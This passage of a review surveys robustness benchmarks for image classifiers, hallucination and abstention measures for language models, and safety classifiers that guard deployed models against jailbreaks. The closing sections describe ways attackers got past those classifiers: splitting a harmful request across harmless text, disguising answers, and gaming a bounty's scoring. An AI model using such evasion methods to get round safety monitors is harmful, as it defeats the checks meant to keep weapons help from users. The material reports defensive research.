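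OpenAI suggested that ordinary classifiers "cheat" by optimizing for the benchmark, like a student who studies only past exam papers. To test this, its researchers fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven shifted datasets didn't improve. Part of a classifier's ImageNet score therefore seems to be specific to ImageNet, though this doesn't explain why CLIP scores highly on other datasets.

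Captions were one possible explanation for CLIP's robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested this by training networks on the same ImageNet pictures with and without their original text. Both kinds of network followed the same trend on most natural shifts, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness, which suggests that the choice of pictures explains it. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions do contribute, and notes that CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in its loss function, data and labels at once. The experiment with matched pictures is the cleaner evidence, but it used far fewer pictures than CLIP did, and captions might matter more at a larger scale.

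CLIP did much worse on pictures its training data hardly covered. It read 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. If CLIP's robustness comes from its pretraining data, this result is expected, and "robustness" slightly overstates what CLIP has. For many users this won't matter, because their inputs are unusual only compared with ImageNet.

### Whether the sets still separate models

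The test sets have outlasted most of the methods developed on them. The *Benchmark Results* page of OpenCLIP, an open project that trains models like CLIP, describes a suite of 38 datasets that includes ImageNet-A, -O and -R. Hendrycks and colleagues selected the ImageNet-O pictures as unclassifiable, but the page lists the dataset under classification, presumably because testers can give a model like CLIP the names of the outlier classes as possible answers.

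In *DINOv3*, Meta's report on a vision model pretrained without labels, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared the model with its predecessor, DINOv2, by training a linear classifier on each. DINOv3 scores about 88% on ImageNet and DINOv2 about 87%. Their scores are about 91% and 81% on ImageNet-R and about 87% and 82% on ImageNet-A, and their mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C are about 20% and 24%. The gap is one point on ImageNet but ten on ImageNet-R, so researchers can still learn something from these sets that they can't from ImageNet. ImageNet-A has little room left for improvement if people really score about 90% on it.

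A good score on ImageNet-C may not predict good performance on other tests. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tests classifiers on pictures from a diffusion model. Stylized training, AugMix and DeepAugment all lowered the error on ImageNet-C, but on these pictures they matched the baseline or did worse. Pretraining on a large dataset helped. This fits the earlier pattern, in which special training helped with the kind of damage it resembled.

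Scale has not removed the problem of small changes either. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested CLIP on ImageNet-P, where AlexNet's instability again counts as 100. One CLIP model built on a ResNet averaged 90, but it was less stable than AlexNet, a network nine years older, on five of the ten kinds of change. A CLIP model built on a vision transformer did better, averaging 65. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues examined how everyday edits such as compression and brightness changes affect the embeddings of six models from OpenAI and Meta. They call the models generally non-robust and report that the edits reduce accuracy in applications that use the embeddings.

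Researchers can always build a harder test set, such as *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), which collects images that classifiers still got wrong in a study of zooming. The best OpenCLIP model in its results labels 15.9% of them correctly. As with ImageNet-A, the images were chosen for their difficulty, so a low score is weak evidence of how often a model fails in use.

ImageNet-C, -A and -R are still used in their original form, as tests. The special training methods have fared worse, because pretraining and larger networks now provide most of what people wanted from them, often across a wider range of distribution shifts.

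### From image tests to language-model tests

Hendrycks worked at the University of California, Berkeley, when he made these datasets. In 2020 he and colleagues published MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language models across 57 subjects, and in 2022 he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In 2025 the center and the company Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. Mazeika, a co-author of Outlier Exposure, is an author of both. Steven Basart and Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, are authors of MMLU.

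Shared authors don't establish that this was one research program that moved from images to text, because a person can work on two unrelated things. Stronger evidence would be a method, dataset or argument that demonstrably carried over from the earlier work to the later.

Humanity's Last Exam may have taken from ImageNet-A the idea of selecting examples that models fail on. It gave each proposed question to leading language models and generally kept it only if they failed, after which people reviewed it. ImageNet-A had filtered photographs in the same way, using a ResNet-50. The resemblance is quite specific, since Hendrycks and colleagues explain that language datasets of the time used such filtering to remove only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A kept only the hardest. But one of the language datasets they list, about ethical judgements, was also by Hendrycks and others, so the idea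 need not have come from ImageNet-A.

The concern with unjustified confidence also carried over from the 2016 demand for a model that can detect when it is performing badly. The ImageNet-A paper measures calibration, meaning whether a classifier that gives a set of answers 60% confidence gets 60% of them right. MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam report calibration alongside accuracy. However, neither exam uses the earlier detection scores or tests whether a model can recognize that a question is unlike its training data.

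The safety argument is the best documented. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks and colleagues, divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and lists anomaly detection under monitoring. Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both this paper and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the same four headings to organize its discussion of safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares them with the 2016 list and notes that the newer scheme is wider because it adds monitoring and effects on society. In both 2024 works, anomaly detection is at most a small part of a much longer list.

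### Where the others went

Several researchers applied their own detection methods to language models. Fort co-wrote *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Anthropic's researchers tried a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance for rejecting strange or harmful requests. Ren and Lakshminarayanan, with colleagues at Google, adapted the same distance in 2022 to models that summarize and translate. Both projects included someone who had worked on the original method, so the link is easy to trace. Sharon Li, a co-author of ODIN and the energy score, also co-wrote the paper on Maximum Concept Matching, which applies the softmax score to CLIP.

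Dietterich kept working on anomaly detection. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), he and Alexander Guyer argued that deep detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of novel ones. Li and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion.

For others the connection is looser. Mazeika led *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of whether attacks can make language models comply with harmful requests. It continues the practice of building shared tests, but it covers known kinds of harm. Nalisnick, known here for the work on generative models and house numbers, worked with Rajeev Verma on classifiers that learn when to pass a case to a human expert. Amodei and colleagues had left open what a system should do once it is uncertain, and this work addresses that question by a different technical route. Kimin Lee, first author of the Mahalanobis paper, published *PEBBLE*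 in 2021 with Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel. It trains agents from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours and does not depend on his detector.

### Would they have got there anyway?

Most of the later work arguably didn't depend on the earlier work. Machine learning as a whole turned to language models after 2020, including researchers who had never worked on OOD detection. Language models were becoming too good for existing tests, so someone was going to write harder ones, and several other groups did.

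The interest in safety also predated ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, gave a grant for Hendrycks and Dietterich's work on ImageNet-C. Someone who chose image robustness because it seemed useful for safety would plausibly have moved to language models once they seemed more important. On that account, the image tests and the Center for AI Safety both came from an interest in safety, and the tests did not lead to the center.

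The early work did give a small group of people practice in building tests that others adopt, and many of them went on to build the next ones together. MMLU's author list overlaps heavily with those of the image datasets. Careers of that sort depend on reputation and on having colleagues to work with, so the early work did influence the later tests, but its influence would have been much the same if the group had started with speech recognition or machine translation.

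The test sets are easier to defend as a legacy because people still run models on the same files, but even they had close substitutes. In 2019, other groups published ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions, and Taori and colleagues could make their main argument from those two and a pair of video datasets.

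## Confidence in language models and the detection of made-up answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. The question is ordinary, so a detector of unusual inputs would probably not have flagged it.

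The usual definition of OOD also fits language models badly. A language model can write any text, so it has no fixed list of classes, and its training data are vast and often undisclosed. Kalai and colleagues name OOD prompts as only one of several sources of error, along with facts too rare to learn and falsehoods in the training data.

### The old scores on language models

Researchers could try the old scores almost unchanged on tasks that still have a list of classes or a kind of text that counts as normal. The likelihood ratio of Zhang and colleagues is one example. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested four other scores on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

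They had the models classify sentences by writing the name of a class. For MSP and the energy score, they used only the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive". For the Mahalanobis distance and the cosine distance, which compares the directions of embeddings, they used the embedding of the input's last token. In one far-OOD test, newsgroup posts were the normal data and the outliers included film reviews and questions. In a near-OOD test, they treated half the types of request to a banking assistant as normal and the other half as OOD, so a request for a transfer might be normal and a question about a balance OOD. The table shows AUROC.

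| Score | Newsgroups, 7B | Newsgroups, 65B | Banking, 7B | Banking, 65B | Banking, 7B fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.7% | 100% | 89.6% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| Cosine | 99.8% | 99.9% | 89.1% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| MSP | 44.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| Energy | 57.1% | 50.8% | 72.2% | 82.6% | 93.0% |

Distance-based scores work without fine-tuning because the embeddings already separate different kinds of text. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and energy scores depend on the probabilities of the class names, and a model often fails to reply with a class name until it is fine-tuned for the task, which fixes most of the problem.

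Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to LLaMA's embeddings spreading out in many directions. Pairs of banking requests average a cosine similarity of 0.55 in LLaMA-7B but 0.999 in RoBERTa, an older model whose embeddings nearly all point the same way. This difference explains less than it seems to, because the Mahalanobis distance did about as well on LLaMA, and RoBERTa without fine-tuning also reached 99.8% with cosine distance on the newsgroup test. Cosine distance has a clearer advantage when normal examples are scarce. With one training example per class, it stayed above 90% on all four of their tests, while the Mahalanobis distance fell to 50% because one example isn't enough to estimate a class's spread.

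So the old formulas carry over to language models, but the experiment used the language model as a classifier. It didn't test whether the scores can be used to distinguish true answers from false ones.

### Deciding when to withhold a text

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, came closer to that question with models that summarize and translate. The natural counterpart of MSP for such a model is the perplexity of its own output:

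perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x))

Here x is the input, y_t is the t-th token of the output and T is the number of tokens. The value is low when the model gave each token a high probability.

Perplexity was a poor detector of out-of-distribution inputs. For a model fine-tuned to summarize BBC articles, perplexity had an AUROC of 42.4% at detecting articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, so the model was usually more confident about these than about BBC articles. A common failure was to summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence to which a model can assign a high probability even when it has nothing to do with the article.

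Ren and colleagues adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance to summarization. Because summaries have no class labels, the researchers fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of the BBC summaries in the training data and another to the embeddings of summaries that the model wrote for general web pages. They then subtracted the distance to the second Gaussian from the distance to the first. This raised AUROC on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles to 95.8%.

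The model summarizes many such articles well, so rejecting them all would be wasteful. Ren and colleagues use the term selective generation for showing an output only when its predicted quality is high enough. They asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with the scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For BBC articles alone, τ was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.05 for the distance. When they added news from other publishers, Reddit stories and dialogues, τ rose to 0.30 for perplexity and 0.39 for the distance.

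Perplexity therefore helps find bad summaries of familiar articles, and the distance helps find groups of articles that the model handles badly. Ren and colleagues combined the two measures by adding their percentile ranks. A summary with a higher perplexity than 90% of the others and a greater distance than 20% scores 110, and the system withholds the highest-scoring summaries. The combined score raised τ to 0.42, which is still a modest correlation.

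The translation results show why quality and novelty need separate measures. The relative distance was poor at detecting legal texts as novel, with an AUROC below 40%, but the model translated those texts especially well, so keeping the translations was correct.

### Predicting one's own errors

Researchers could also test whether a model can predict which questions it will get right, without comparing inputs with training data. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters.

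Kadavath and colleagues found that the largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. This resembles the old problem of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown an airplane and still labels it a cat or a dog.

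"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" had a model answer open questions and then asked it whether each answer was true or false. The probability the model assigned to "true", called P(True), was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples. These estimates improved with 20 solved examples in the prompt, and improved further on short-answer tasks when the model could compare five of its own answers to the question.

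They also trained the model to predict, before answering, the probability that it would be right, called P(IK) for "I know". To label the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The table shows how well P(IK) separated the questions that the largest model usually answered correctly from the others.

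| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| Story completion | 60.6% | 85.3% |
| Writing Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% |
| School mathematics | 62.4% | 75.2% |

A classifier that predicts whether a language model knows an answer can also receive inputs unlike its training data. The version trained only on trivia gave uniformly low probabilities on story completion, even for passages the model could complete. It did respond sensibly to some changes it hadn't been trained on. For example, P(IK), the predicted probability that the model knows the answer, rose when the prompt included a document that helped answer the question.

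P(IK) may measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether a particular model can answer it. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

### Semantic entropy

A model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a detector. They sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. The score is the entropy of the groups:

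SE = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability of group i. Farquhar and colleagues normally compute it from the token probabilities, but counting the answers in each group works about as well and needs no access to the model's internals.

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and six of the ten answers mean 1932, three mean 1934 and one means 1930. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

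A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten different years would give ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Grouping by meaning matters because the six answers for 1932 may all be worded differently. If all ten answers were worded differently, an entropy based on wording would be 2.30 nats even if they all gave the same year.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, Google searches, and mathematics. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Semantic entropy averaged 79.0%, compared with 69.8% for P(True), 69.1% for entropy computed from plain token probabilities, and 68.7% for a classifier trained on the model's embeddings to predict errors.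 The classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, while semantic entropy needs no training. Semantic entropy still misranked about one in five pairs of wrong and right answers.

Checking longer texts takes more steps. One method splits a text into separate claims, has a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions. In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true.

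### Errors that repeat

If a model gives the same wrong year ten times, all the answers fall into one group and the entropy is 0, the same as for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address such errors, which can come from common misconceptions in the training data. They aim to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their tests counted every kind of error, so the 79% includes some that the method could not have caught.

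Later training may worsen this blind spot. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain. Grouping can also cause false alarms. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

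Another obstacle is that sampling many answers takes five to ten times as much computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a small classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activations during a single answer, which removes almost all of the extra computation. However, a classifier that estimates semantic entropy accurately should also miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

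Semantic entropy is still used. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes the version that counts answers and divides the resulting entropy by its maximum possible value. In the bridge example, this division would change 0.90 to 0.39.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain the made-up birthdays with a link between writing and classifying. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and treat a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that

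error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong responses, and δ measures miscalibration. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of such statements and δ is close to zero, it gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong when it writes.

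Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how much the model is missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a well-calibrated model should make up at least about 20% of birthdays after pretraining. Pretraining encourages this calibration.

The result does not make hallucination inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a separate proof that no language model can match the truth on every input. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid all errors by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know", though it would be much less useful.

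"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing after further training largely because of how developers grade them. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance is worth nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

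Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline. The incentive is sound, but a model can only follow it if it has a good estimate of p, which is what P(True) and semantic entropy try to supply.

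### Do current models abstain?

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly.

In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but only third on the index, with 20 points. These figures imply that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined about 6%. Its hallucination rate, or how often it gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one, was therefore about 86% (37/43). In the autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54 points, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and 46 points. By the same calculation, Fable 5.1's hallucination rate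 was about 69%, so the best models have clearly improved but still guess often.

A low hallucination rate isn't enough either. In an Artificial Analysis ranking from around September, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small must have been unable to answer many of the questions, and it presumably declined almost all of those.

Some questions have no answer, such as a mathematics problem with a missing number. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were not much better at declining to answer such questions. It also found that training models to reason step by step made their answers more accurate but made them worse at abstaining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger models tend to abstain better, but it compared only reasoning models, so the two findings may be compatible.

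*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the finding about reasoning. In its comparison, reasoning models abstained less well than versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. They also wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. Rewarding them for efficient reasoning improved abstention, so the decline in abstention seems at least partly reversible.

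### Where the methods came from

The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues come directly from OOD detection and use its formulas. The practice of declining uncertain cases is much older, and Ren and colleagues cite a 1957 paper on character recognition as an example.

The work of Kadavath and colleagues is less closely connected to the earlier OOD research. They cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as one of several works on calibration, and they present their own work as a step towards honest models. Two of the authors, Fort and Amodei, had worked on earlier safety and OOD research. Their method of asking a model whether its own answer is true did not come from that research, because the image classifiers of 2016 could not answer such a question.

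Semantic entropy comes from probabilistic machine learning, which had long used the entropy of a model's predictions to measure uncertainty. The new step was to compute entropy over meanings. Farquhar and Gal, who helped develop the method, had criticized the concept of OOD data in 2022, and the method does not test whether a question is unusual. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) continues this tradition with a Bayesian estimate that requires less computation. The theory of Kalai and colleagues instead draws on computational learning theory and Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

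Research on made-up answers continues one half of Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, the detection of a model's errors. For language models, this has become a large field of its own. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), has one chapter on hallucination and another on uncertainty, and covers OOD detection in part of a third chapter, on distribution shift.

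The separation isn't complete. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that semantic entropy misses some of a model's uncertainty because it relies on probabilities after the softmax. They keep the grouping by meaning but compute an energy from the logits, and report that this detects hallucinations significantly better. The 2020 energy paper criticized MSP for the same reason. But a falsehood a model has learned as thoroughly as a fact would presumably also produce large logits.

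## Safety classifiers and novelty detectors on deployed language models

Developers of language models worry about accurate answers to dangerous requests, such as instructions for producing a chemical weapon, as well as made-up answers. They train their models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. Many developers therefore add a separate monitor that checks the prompt, the answer or both. They can train the monitor to recognize harmful text and block it, or to recognize normal use and flag everything else. The second approach is one-class anomaly detection applied to text, and it appeals to developers because it might catch attacks nobody has thought of yet.

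### Training text from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took the first approach at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. A non-expert who wants to build a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use.

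The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content includes information on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse requests writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Sharma and colleagues then multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add harmless text from contractors.

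When a new danger appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new training text without waiting for real examples. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted categories essential too, because without them the classifiers would block too many legitimate requests.

One classifier reads the prompt. Another reads the answer while the model is writing it, and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Its loss is

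Loss = λ · L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier. L_next is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ is its weight.

During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace p_t, the estimate at token t, with the highest estimate so far. Suppose the estimates for a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would cut the answer off at the second token, so the low third estimate comes too late. With the running maximum, the third estimate counts as 0.9, and the loss reflects the wrongful cutoff that a user would notice.

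### What the first classifiers achieved

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

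The improved version used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons and had a much longer list of permitted content. Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests on it using jailbreak techniques that were not in the training data. The jailbreak success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to under 5% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

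The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The figure also depends on how much the rules cover. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the false positive rate on the same service was about 1.74%. The success rate may not hold against a determined person, who would adapt to the defence in a way an automated test doesn't.

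The human testers had adapted, but mainly to the scoring, in which a language model counted how many expected details each answer contained. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others gained points by getting the model to write very long answers. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than one would expect from their scores.

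### A much cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had found two general ways past the older design. They could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Because a classifier that reads only the answer may miss such a disguise, Cunningham and colleagues used a single classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. This made the system more robust but increased the compute it needed by half.

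They then reduced the cost by screening everything with a cheap monitor and sending only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. In the final version, the cheap monitor is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t contains the activations from all layers at token t, w and b are learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

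The probe scores every token, but the training labels apply only to complete exchanges. A harmful answer may begin with the same innocent sentence as a harmless one, and a simple loss would push the probe towards 50% throughout that sentence. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logits over the last 16 tokens and weight each position in proportion to the exponential of that average. If three positions have averages of −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then give the innocent opening of a harmful answer a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless text, any confident alarm gets most of the weight and a large penalty.

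On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score for those exchanges was 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Averaging helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2017 paper on deep ensembles as one precedent.

The table compares four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

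| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. However, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, so most of the improvement did not come from the new architecture. The reduction in compute is much more striking.

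The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious jailbreak of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. If it had been as vulnerable as the older design, and attempts were independent, the expected number would have been 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions from either of the last two systems, but expert testers outside it found universal jailbreaks for the one without a probe.

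A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. The figure includes both justified and wrongful refusals, but real attempts to build weapons must be very rare, so most of the 500 are probably mistakes.

### Is this Outlier Exposure under another name?

Developers of safety classifiers, like those using Outlier Exposure (OE), don't have the inputs they will eventually face, so they construct substitutes and hope that the detector generalizes. Testing the classifiers on unfamiliar jailbreak techniques is also broadly similar to how Hendrycks and colleagues tested OE on kinds of outliers that were absent from training.

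But Constitutional Classifiers learn a different task. Outlier Exposure (OE) trains a network to give uncertain predictions on outliers because they have no correct label, whereas every text that Sharma and colleagues generate has one, harmful or harmless. A novelty detector should flag a request for a chemistry lesson in medieval verse, while a safety classifier should let it through. The harm is also the same in training and in use, and only its disguise changes. Constitutional Classifiers are therefore better described as ordinary supervised classifiers trained on synthetic data.

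Because the same model writes both the harmful and the harmless examples, a machine-like style doesn't indicate the label. The detector is therefore less likely to learn merely to recognize machine-written text than one trained with synthetic outliers.

This approach works only for harms that someone has identified in advance. A classifier for weapons is not designed to flag a new kind of fraud, however unusual the conversation.

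### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust the Typical* that developers should model safe text instead of listing harms. They start from the typical set, an idea Nalisnick and colleagues had used for images. They hold that safe prompts occupy a fairly concentrated region of the embedding space and that an attack has to leave that region to work.

Their method, T3, turns each prompt into embeddings with three existing text models. For each model, it uses four measures to describe where the prompt lies relative to a collection of safe prompts. Each safe prompt has a neighbourhood that extends to its k-th nearest safe prompt. The first two measures are whether the new prompt falls inside any of these neighbourhoods and how many it falls inside. The other two are whether the new prompt's own neighbourhood contains any safe prompts and what share of them it contains.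 A one-class detector, fitted to these 12 numbers for safe prompts, then scores the new prompt.

For example, if three safe prompts lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and k is 1, their neighbourhoods run from −1 to 1, 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. A new prompt at 1.5 lies inside two of them, but one at 6 looks unusual because it lies inside none.

In the last two measures, a new prompt's neighbourhood extends to the nearest other new prompt, so the prompt's score can depend on what other people are sending. If the only other new prompt is the one at 1.5, the neighbourhood of the prompt at 6 runs from 1.5 to 10.5 and contains a safe prompt. If there is also a new prompt at 6.2, the neighbourhood shrinks to between 5.8 and 6.2 and contains no safe prompts. An attack may therefore be easier to detect among many similar attacks, as in a benchmark, than alone among ordinary requests.

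Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful text. The prompts came from three public collections of instructions for assistants. The table compares one version of T3 with the guard model PolyGuard. The false alarm rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful texts.

| Harmful texts | AUROC, T3 | False alarms, T3 | AUROC, PolyGuard | False alarms, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
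| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 78.3% | 53.2% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 99.1% | 3.5% | 87.9% | 22.2% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 96.8% | 17.2% | 79.0% | 54.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 95.8% | 17.3% | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 45.4% | 79.0% | 72.0% |
| HarmBench | 81.0% | 58.5% | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% | 80.7% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 87.1% |

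T3 does extremely well on offensive posts and hate speech but much worse on several sets of harmful requests. On XSTest, it is only slightly better than guessing. The unsafe prompts in XSTest are mostly short, plainly worded questions, which is evidence against the claim that harmful prompts must look atypical.

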